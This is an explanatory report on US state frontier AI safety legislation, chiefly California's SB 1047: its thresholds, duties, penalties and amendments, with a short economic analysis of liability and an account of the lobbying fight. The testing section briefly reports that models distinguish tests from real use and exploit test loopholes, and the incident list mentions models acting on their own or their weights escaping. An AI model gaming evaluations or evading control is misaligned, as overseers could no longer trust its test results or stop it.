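# State frontier AI safety laws in the United States: mandates, disclosure and industry opposition

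## The kinds of rule a legislature can choose from

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models, in order to prevent rare but very large harms. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but some states have passed their own. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Bills are pending in Massachusetts and Michigan.

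States have often acted on technology before Congress. In *Technology Federalism*, Kohler (2025) gives the example of privacy. California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018, and by early 2025 at least nineteen states had comprehensive laws of their own. Congress can still override state rules with a national one, which lawyers call preemption.

Legislators drafting these laws have little evidence to work with. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some legislators have responded with prescriptive laws, which specify what developers must do or achieve. Others have preferred transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents but largely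 let them decide what the plans contain.

### Which models and which harms

These laws cover frontier models, which most of the texts define as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

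The amount of computing used to train a model is a stand-in for how dangerous it is. Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but a developer knows roughly how much computing it is about to use, and more computing in training still tends to produce a more capable model. The stand-in is becoming less reliable, though. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which a count of training operations misses. Newsom made a related objection in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones.

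As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union's AI Act already imposes its heaviest duties on developers of models in that lower range. Epoch's counts rely on estimates, so the true number above the American threshold of 10^26 may well be higher.

Most of the bills add a money threshold. SB 1047 covered models whose training computing cost at least $100 million. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill instead use company revenue, placing the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million a year. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold for training operations will gradually cover start-ups and university groups. A revenue test keeps the costliest duties on firms that can afford lawyers and safety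 staff, but revenue does not necessarily track risk. Some legislators grew concerned about this gap because of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a reported cost of only $6 million. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a special tier, starting at $5 million, for models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one), but the final text dropped it, according to CSIS. Michigan's bill still has a $5 million threshold, but only for developers that have also spent over $100 million on computing for their models in the previous twelve months.

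The state bills cover a narrow set of extreme harms, usually called catastrophic risks. All of them include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most of the newer ones add a developer losing control of its model. The recent texts set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage (earlier drafts had 100 deaths, and SB 1047 had $500 million). European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A state law of this type does not cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, even if such systems affect many people.

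### Six obligations, from light to heavy

The obligations that the American bills place on covered developers can be ranked roughly by strictness, and each requires the government to have a different kind of knowledge.

1. **Publish a safety framework.** The developer writes and publishes its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Officials need only check that the document exists and covers the topics that the statute lists.
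2. **Follow the framework.** A departure from the published plan becomes a violation of law. To detect one, officials need internal records, or employees who are willing to talk.
3. **Undergo a compliance audit.** An outside firm checks whether the developer obeys the law and its own safety framework. Officials must be able to tell a rigorous auditor from an obliging one.
4. **Submit the model to outside evaluation.** Testers examine what the model itself can do or tends to do, as distinct from the company's paperwork and conduct. They need access to the model and scarce technical skill, and somebody has to decide which results are alarming.
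5. **Meet a standard.** The state may write the standard itself, for example a test that a model must pass, and then it needs to know in advance what safety requires. Or the statute may impose a duty of reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a sensible person would take in the circumstances. A court then does the judging, usually after something has gone wrong and with expert witnesses on both sides.
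6. **Answer for the outcome.** The developer pays for harm, holds back a dangerous model or shuts one down. Liability requires proof of who caused the harm. A ban on release requires a judgement of danger before there is any harm to point to, and a shutdown order is of little use once copies have left the developer's control.

The order is rough, since a thorough audit of a detailed framework may well cost a company more than a vague duty of care that no court ever applies. Most of the laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which each statute defines for itself, and that duty can accompany any of the six kinds of rule.

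### When disclosure changes behaviour

A rule that only requires publication works through people's reactions to what is published. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) calls this process an action cycle. The law makes an organisation disclose new information, readers notice it and change their choices, and the organisation notices their response and changes its conduct. If any step fails, the disclosure has no effect. Fung, Weil and colleagues think the most important condition is that the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both readers and disclosers.

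Disclosure worked in Los Angeles County, which has required restaurants since 1997 to show an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners see it as they choose where to eat. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, measured hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Disclosure was less effective for medical errors. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that mistakes in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some states began to require disclosure. These rules did little, because telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took expert investigation, few people were present when errors happened, and patients still chose hospitals by their doctor's advice or what their insurance would cover.

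The wider record of disclosure policies is mixed too. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen of them and concluded that they are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for.

A developer's safety framework is much more like the hospital report than the restaurant grade. It is long and technical, and each company writes its own, which makes comparison hard. A deeper problem is that ordinary buyers have little reason to read it. A diner who reads a hygiene grade protects her own health, but the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly be strangers to the developer's customers.

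Specialists might read AI companies' disclosures even if most people can't understand them. Company accounts are also unreadable to most people, but *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) explains that brokers, analysts and fund managers read them on investors' behalf, so companies watch the reaction closely. For AI, the equivalent readers would be outside researchers, journalists, insurers, large business customers and the company's own staff. Government might also use the disclosures. The same policy brief describes a 1975 federal law that made banks publish data on their mortgage lending. The early figures suggested discrimination, and Congress then let regulators consider the data when a bank wanted approval for a merger. In the same way, a transparency law can give legislators the evidence for a stricter rule later. An expert report that Newsom commissioned after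 his veto also emphasized transparency.

For companies that already publish safety frameworks, the main effect of a law that requires only publication may be that they can no longer quietly stop. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, when hardly any law required it.

### Plans that bind

Requiring a company to have a plan is an old regulatory technique. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity they govern. A technology-based rule governs the acting stage by prescribing equipment or steps. A performance-based rule governs outputs, for example by limiting emissions. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, and write down the result.

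They argue that management-based rules make most sense under two conditions. The first is that officials cannot cheaply measure the output they care about, which rules out performance standards. The second is that firms differ too much from one another, or change too fast, for any single prescribed technology to suit them. Frontier AI meets the first condition about as fully as any industry could, since the output is a catastrophe that has not happened. The closest of their own cases is chemical accidents, where no laboratory test can establish that a plant is safe. Frontier AI meets the second condition because it changes fast, and a control method written into law this year could be obsolete the next. The American chemical safety rule they describe covered more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for officials to approve each plan in advance. A state would oversee only a handful of AI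 developers, so it could read every plan closely if it had staff who understood them.

A legislature that makes firms write a plan must also decide whether to make them carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer compare the cost of planning with the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which the firm learns only by planning. Left alone, a firm plans if the expected gain exceeds the cost of planning, and carries out the plan if the gain turns out to be positive. Where the gain is usually positive and firms simply have not looked, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this idea in its toxics law, which makes firms plan to cut their use of dangerous chemicals but does not make them follow the plans or show them to the public. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Where the precaution costs the firm more than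 the firm gains, a firm will plan but not act unless it is compelled to. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most commonly lack sufficient reason either to plan or to follow through. Federal food safety rules for meat and fish accordingly require both.

Precautions against catastrophe probably belong in that last group, because most of the benefit goes to the public, while delaying a release immediately costs the developer money.

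Enforcement can discourage planning, which they illustrate with numbers. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, leaving an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. If the law requires a written plan anyway, the firm has reason to write as little as possible. A law that holds an AI developer to its own safety framework, but sets few requirements for what the framework must contain, similarly gives the developer reason to promise only what is vague or already done.

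Legislatures can specify what a required plan must contain. The Massachusetts toxics law requires little more than a comprehensive evaluation of "appropriate technologies", so an inspector will struggle to identify a violation. The federal chemical accident rule, by contrast, lists eight kinds of operating instruction, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Detailed requirements are easier to enforce, but they take away the flexibility that was the reason for using plans.

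Laws range from purely prescriptive to purely transparency-based, and few are at either end. A framework that a company must publish and then obey is partly a mandate, even though the company wrote the terms. A law becomes more prescriptive with each topic it requires the framework to cover, each approval it requires from an official and each penalty it sets for departing from the framework. SB 1047 was also mixed. Kohler describes it as combining a duty of care with written safety protocols and a capability to shut models down.

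### Checks by outsiders

Whether anyone can verify a plan depends on who checks it. Coglianese and Lazer report that in the early years of the food safety rules, federal inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the production line was not running, so they read paperwork instead. After three years, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but those inspectors could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, because they didn't know enough microbiology to judge whether the plan was any good. AI regulators therefore seem to need expertise at least as much as access.

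Private auditors can supply some of that expertise, and an audit firm that sees several companies learns things that one inspector would not. But an auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to be lenient, so officials have to watch the auditor as well as the company. Coglianese and Lazer, writing soon after the American accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, had those scandals in mind. Whistleblower protection is a cheap supplement, since employees already know whether the company keeps honest records.

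Outside evaluation of a model doesn't rely on the developer's paperwork, but the science is shaky. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous model might therefore pass, which weakens any rule that makes release depend on a test result, as well as a developer's claim in court that a clean evaluation proved it had been careful.

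### Liability when the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Liability appears to spare the state most of this trouble, because officials do not need to know how to make a model safe. They let the developer decide and make it pay if it decides badly. Ordinary state tort law already lets injured people sue, so some liability exists without a new statute.

The standard analysis of when liability works better than regulation is the legal economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which identifies four considerations. Liability does better where private parties understand the risk better than officials do, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after an accident. Regulation does better where the injurer could not pay for the full harm or might never be sued.

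An example with invented figures illustrates the reasoning about payment. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. A $15 million safeguard would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
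| Expected payment by the developer | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The safeguard costs $15 million and gains society $100 million, so it is worth having. The developer saves only $10 million, because bankruptcy caps its losses at $10 billion, so it skips the safeguard. If victims have only an even chance of tracing the disaster to the developer and winning in court, its saving falls to $5 million. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) uses x for spending on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident given that spending, h for the harm, q for the chance of a suit and y for the firm's assets. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, but the firm minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), so it takes too little care whenever y is smaller than h or q is below 1.

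Insurance alone does not solve this problem. At an actuarially fair price, full cover for the disaster would cost the unprotected developer $200 million, ten times its own expected loss, and most of that premium would cover harm it would never have paid for.

The example so far assumes liability without fault, where the developer pays for any disaster, however careful it was. Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing even if disaster follows. The safeguard then saves it the full $20 million, so spending $15 million on it makes sense. If the developer has an even chance of escaping suit, the saving drops back to $10 million and it skips the safeguard again. A duty of care therefore deters better than liability without fault when a firm's assets are limited, but it does not remove the problem, and courts must work out what reasonable care means in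 a field with few settled practices.

The largest AI developers could pay for a $1 billion disaster, the minimum in most of the statutes. A disaster of that size might bankrupt a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and no company could pay for the pandemics that most worry the bills' supporters. But developers know far more about their models than any state agency does, which is an argument against relying on regulators.

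Shavell concluded that when some considerations favor regulation and others favor liability, it is usually best to use both. The state sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if regulation were the only tool, and the threat of suits leads riskier firms to exceed it. In his numerical example (small accidents, with harms from $10,000 to $100,000), liability alone worked better than a uniform standard when firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, and the two together worked better still. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance, the incentive from liability was so weak that it added nothing to the standard. A legislature therefore has to consider how likely a successful lawsuit is before it relies on liability.

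### How a bill becomes law, and where the governor bargains

A state bill starts in one chamber of the legislature. Committees hold hearings and amend it, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. Both must approve the same text before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto with a supermajority, which is two-thirds of each chamber in California and New York, but they seldom try against a governor of their own party.

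The threat of a veto gives the governor influence long before a bill is ready to sign. In California the governor must accept or reject an ordinary bill as the legislature passed it, so the governor's staff and the bill's author bargain while the legislature can still amend the text. An author who misjudges what the governor will accept may lose the whole bill.

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it. The governor agrees on the changes with legislative leaders, then signs the original text on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session. The follow-up bill is called a chapter amendment because each act the governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The governor can obtain substantial rewriting in return for signing, and for some weeks or months the text on the books differs from the version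 everyone expects to apply.

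## What California's SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and passed it at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Accounts of the bill from that year often disagree because they describe different drafts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, the version that both chambers approved and sent to the governor.

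### Covered models

A "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, not counting salaries or data. The developer calculated the cost itself, using average cloud computing prices when training began, so a company with its own data centers could not avoid coverage by citing lower costs.

The bill's two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1. At half that price, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have cost $75 million and so would not have been covered. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation unless the legislature passed another law. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, concluded in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047*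 that once computing became cheap enough, the agency could still narrow the law by raising the operations threshold, but could not extend it to more developers by lowering the threshold.

The bill also covered fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and become its developer. For smaller changes, thezvi took the original developer to remain responsible, because the altered copy was a "derivative" of its model. But the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and also cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was presumably a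 drafting mistake, and a court might not have applied the definition literally, since other clauses required developers to guard against unsafe modifications.

### Critical harm

The developer's duties all referred to "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
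- mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The California Legislature never defined "mass casualties" in SB 1047, but it did exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, illustrated the limits of this exclusion in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* with the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a usable recipe for a weapon. The papers are public, but most people could not find and combine them, so the exclusion would not apply.

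The developer also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. In their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's model.

### Duties before training

SB 1047 would have required a developer to secure its model before training began, including against sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training run and every copy or derivative under its control. This duty would not have extended to downloaded copies, which are outside the developer's control, although some advocates of open models feared that it would outlaw releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it. thezvi regarded the exclusion of downloaded copies as a special exemption for the models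 that nobody could switch off in an emergency.

The developer then had to write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The framework had to:

- specify protections that, if carried out, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them
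- identify a testing procedure, and explain how it dealt with later modifications and with the chance that the model could help somebody build another dangerous one
- describe when the developer would order a full shutdown
- explain how the developer could change the framework

The bill would have required the developer to follow the framework as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the framework every year. The developer would also have had to publish a copy, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. California's Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted version.

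The first requirement in the list would have given developers less reason to promise very little in their frameworks, because adopting one too weak to amount to reasonable care would itself have broken the law.

### Duties before use or release

More duties would have applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided them by keeping the model for internal use.

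The bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The strictest clause would have barred the developer from using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

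SB 1047 did not specify how probable a harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable. Courts make a similar judgment in negligence cases, where they weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger it would reduce. Those cases follow an injury, but a developer would have violated SB 1047 as soon as it released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if no one had been hurt.

### Audits, statements and incident reports

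From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside firm every year to audit its compliance. The auditor would have examined the company's internal controls, listed any violations and signed a report, and the developer would have published a redacted copy. The bill did not require an outside evaluation of the model itself. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow, and few of those existed.

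The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement within 30 days of first using or releasing a model, and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it. The statement had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the company's own framework was to be insufficient. An executive who doubted the safeguards would therefore have had to disclose the doubt in the statement or sign something misleading.

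Critical safety incidents required a report within 72 hours of the developer learning of them. The bill defined these as events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request
- the theft, escape, malicious use or accidental release of its weights
- a critical failure of the developer's controls
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm

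Nobody had to have been hurt.

### Computing clusters, employees and the board

The bill would have placed separate duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, defined as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

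The bill would have let employees report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe the developer was breaking the safety rules. They could also have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm when nobody had broken any law, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers could not have stopped employees from reporting or punished them for it, and the same protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who used it a monthly update.

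A new Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, five appointed by the governor, subject to state Senate confirmation, and four by legislative leaders. The governor's five seats included one for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's operations thresholds, audit rules and annual safety guidance. Developers would have had to "consider" the guidance but could have chosen not to follow it. The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, if the legislature later funded it.

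### What the Attorney General could do, and when

Only the Attorney General could have sued to enforce the developer's safety duties. The remedies would have depended on who broke the law and whether the violation did any damage.

| Violation | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| A developer's violation causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft | Penalty of up to 10% of training compute cost, or up to 30% for a later violation; damages; injunction |
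| A developer's violation creates an imminent risk or threat to public safety | The same penalties; injunction |
| A developer breaks a safety duty, with no harm and no imminent risk | Injunction, or a court's declaration that the developer broke the law |
| A developer silences or punishes a whistleblower in breach of the Labor Code | The Labor Code's existing civil penalty |
| A computing cluster operator or an auditor breaks its own duties | Up to $50,000, then up to $100,000, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations |

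SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for any later one, with that computing priced at average cloud rates at the time of training. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The penalties could have applied only from January 1, 2026. They would not have increased with the size of the disaster, but damages would have, and a court could have added punitive damages.

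SB 1047's penalty clause covered death, bodily harm, harm to property, and theft or misappropriation of property, with no minimum amount. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, although thezvi summarized the fines as following critical harms. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity and somebody stole the model weights as a result, the state could probably have sought a penalty even if the thief never used them.

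A developer that failed to publish its framework, with nobody hurt or in imminent danger, would have faced an injunction at most. The clause on injunctions does not mention harm, but Calvin explained that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General would therefore have had to persuade a judge that the missing framework, or a weak safeguard, threatened harm that money could not repair.

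To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, which under the bill were "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's safety framework, whether it had followed the framework, how the framework and its implementation compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other developers could have raised standards over time, since one company's improvement would make its rivals look careless. It could also have protected developers if all of them were equally lax.

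Another clause would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if a developer had purposely and unreasonably structured them to limit its liability, and if that structure would frustrate recovery. This would have stopped developers from capping their losses by placing a model in a subsidiary with few assets, but it would not have helped where the whole group was too small to pay.

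### How the text changed between March and August

The March 20 draft was quite different. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a bill that had no cost threshold and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably rule out that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it. A developer that could make this determination certified it under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt the safeguards, the shutdown capability and a safety framework.

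CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible". This objection had some merit, since the developer had to rule out dangerous abilities in a model it had not yet trained. Later drafts renamed the easier route a "limited duty exemption". In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption, which would have made every covered developer subject to all the duties, but by then the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

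The June version had a stronger regulator than the final text. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on violations, accredited auditors and charged fees to cover its costs. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before it could use or release a model. This requirement was fairly close to licensing, although no official would have approved a model and the committee said the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime".

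Wiener announced the last large set of amendments on August 15, many of them along lines that the AI developer Anthropic had suggested. Calvin lists the main ones:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and the Government Operations Agency took over its three most important tasks: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.
- Compliance statements no longer carried a penalty for perjury, though existing law on false documents still applied.
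- "Reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk became "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law.
- Developers could settle the specific tests before release, where earlier drafts had wanted them before training.
- The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning became permanent.
- Developers had to publish their safety frameworks and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the Division.

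The annual audit replaced the certificate, so an auditor could still expose a violation but could no longer hold up a release.

The August changes also reversed which remedies depended on harm or an imminent threat. According to the committees' summaries, earlier drafts required one of these for orders to delete or shut down a model, but not for the percentage penalties. The final text required one for the penalties but not for injunctions, and it no longer named deletion or shutdown as remedies. Since courts require a threat of irreparable injury for an injunction anyway, the loss of early fines was probably the larger practical change. A developer could have skipped the required paperwork for years without paying any percentage penalties, as long as there was no harm or imminent threat.

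### A mandate, or a duty to write and follow a plan?

Supporters called the bill light-touch. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stressed that developers could choose their own methods for meeting requirements such as security and shutdown, and thezvi argued that transparency was the bill's main addition to existing law. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) described the bill to its clients as more demanding, with "significant testing, governance, and reporting hurdles" before training and a ban on deploying dangerous models. Part of this description was out of date. Pillsbury told developers to keep users away from "hazardous capabilities", a term absent from the enrolled text, and did not mention that the 10% penalty required harm or imminent risk.

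Sorting the developer's duties by who decides what satisfies them makes the disagreement easier to judge.

| Duty | Type of rule | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the safety framework and audit report | Transparency | The developer, within the topics listed in the statute |
| Send compliance statements and incident reports | Reporting to the state | The statute |
| Follow the framework as written | Binding plan | The developer, when it writes the plan |
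| Hire an auditor every year | Compliance audit | The auditor, under state rules |
| Be able to shut the model down | Mandate | The statute sets the result, the developer the method |
| Secure the model and install safeguards | Duty of care | A court |
| Do not use or release a model at unreasonable risk | Prohibition | A court |

The first four rows take up most of the text and would have required most of the compliance work, which supports the supporters' reading. But less of the information would have been public than thezvi suggested. He described developers publishing their safety test results and risk assessments, whereas the enrolled text required them only to keep the test records and send the assessments to the Attorney General. It exempted the full framework and audit report from California's public records law, but not the compliance statements, so journalists might have obtained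 some of those statements by request.

The last three rows still make SB 1047 a prescriptive law. A developer could have written, published and fully followed a framework and still broken the law, because following the framework would have been only one sign of reasonable care, and the developer would not have had the final say on whether it was good enough.

The prohibition on release, however, would have been hard to enforce before a model came out. Developers would have had up to 30 days after release to submit the compliance statement, and the bill gave the Attorney General no express right to see test results before then. The office could read the published framework and request the unredacted version, but these describe how a company will test a model and need not include the results. The Frontier Model Division had been removed from the bill, which also left no specialist staff to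 advise on violations. The Attorney General's best chance of stopping a dangerous release would probably have been a report from an employee beforehand.

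## The campaign against SB 1047 and the governor's veto

The California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024. Most of the public fight took place over the next four months, as the bill went through the Assembly and then to Governor Newsom.

### Who took which side

Two investment firms led the early opposition. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies, organised a letter from more than 130 start-up founders, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

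Both firms claimed to be defending small companies against market leaders that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* disputed this, noting that no large technology company had publicly backed the bill and that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to trade groups that did, though members do not always share a trade group's position. The Assembly Judiciary Committee listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Meta as having "concerns".

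The trade groups still opposed the bill after the August amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto it, arguing that no amendment could fix it. NetChoice (2024), which represents internet companies, made a similar request with seven other groups.

Some of the most influential opponents were Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, and a week later she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". She denied that her opposition was related to a possible race between Wiener and her daughter for her House seat. Academic critics included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist,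 and Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher.

The opponents often cited one another. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that Li and the House members made false claims about the bill, that Pelosi then cited both, and that OpenAI in turn cited Pelosi and the House members.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its best-known academic supporters, the modern AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to the state's leaders with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, backed the bill in late August, though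 he described the decision as a "tough call". In September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign, many of them contradicting their employer.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic (2024) initially declined to support the bill as it stood, but said in a letter of July 23 that it would do so if the legislature accepted all its amendments. Its amendments would still have required developers to publish a safety framework, but the state would not have decided what belonged in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could have acted only if a developer failed to publish or follow its framework, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court could have counted a poor framework against the developer in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

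Anthropic based this proposal partly on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework, but applying it to a product launch for the first time exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic reasoned that if it found its own rules unclear, a state agency with no experience building frontier models might well require the wrong things.

Wiener's August amendments gave Anthropic some of what it wanted by removing the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. But they did not remove the customer checks for computing clusters, extend the 72-hour deadline for incident reports to the 15 days Anthropic had requested, or limit whistleblower protection to direct employees.

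On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. It worried about injunctions issued before any harm occurred and about how the state might use its power over auditors. It expected prescriptive rules to make more sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in as little as two to three years. Though short of an endorsement, this position made it harder to argue that no frontier developer could accept the bill.

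### Start-ups

Opponents argued most often that the bill would hurt small companies. Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and a16z on July 1 that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A month later, a16z (2024) answered that some AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors, that the rules on fine-tuning had no minimum cost, and that rapid growth in computing would soon bring many more companies under the law.

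The first point is partly right. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues conceded that the largest start-ups could afford such models, so Wiener exaggerated when he said that the bill covered no start-ups. But a company that spends $100 million on computing for one model is not a small business. The August amendments settled the second point by setting a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

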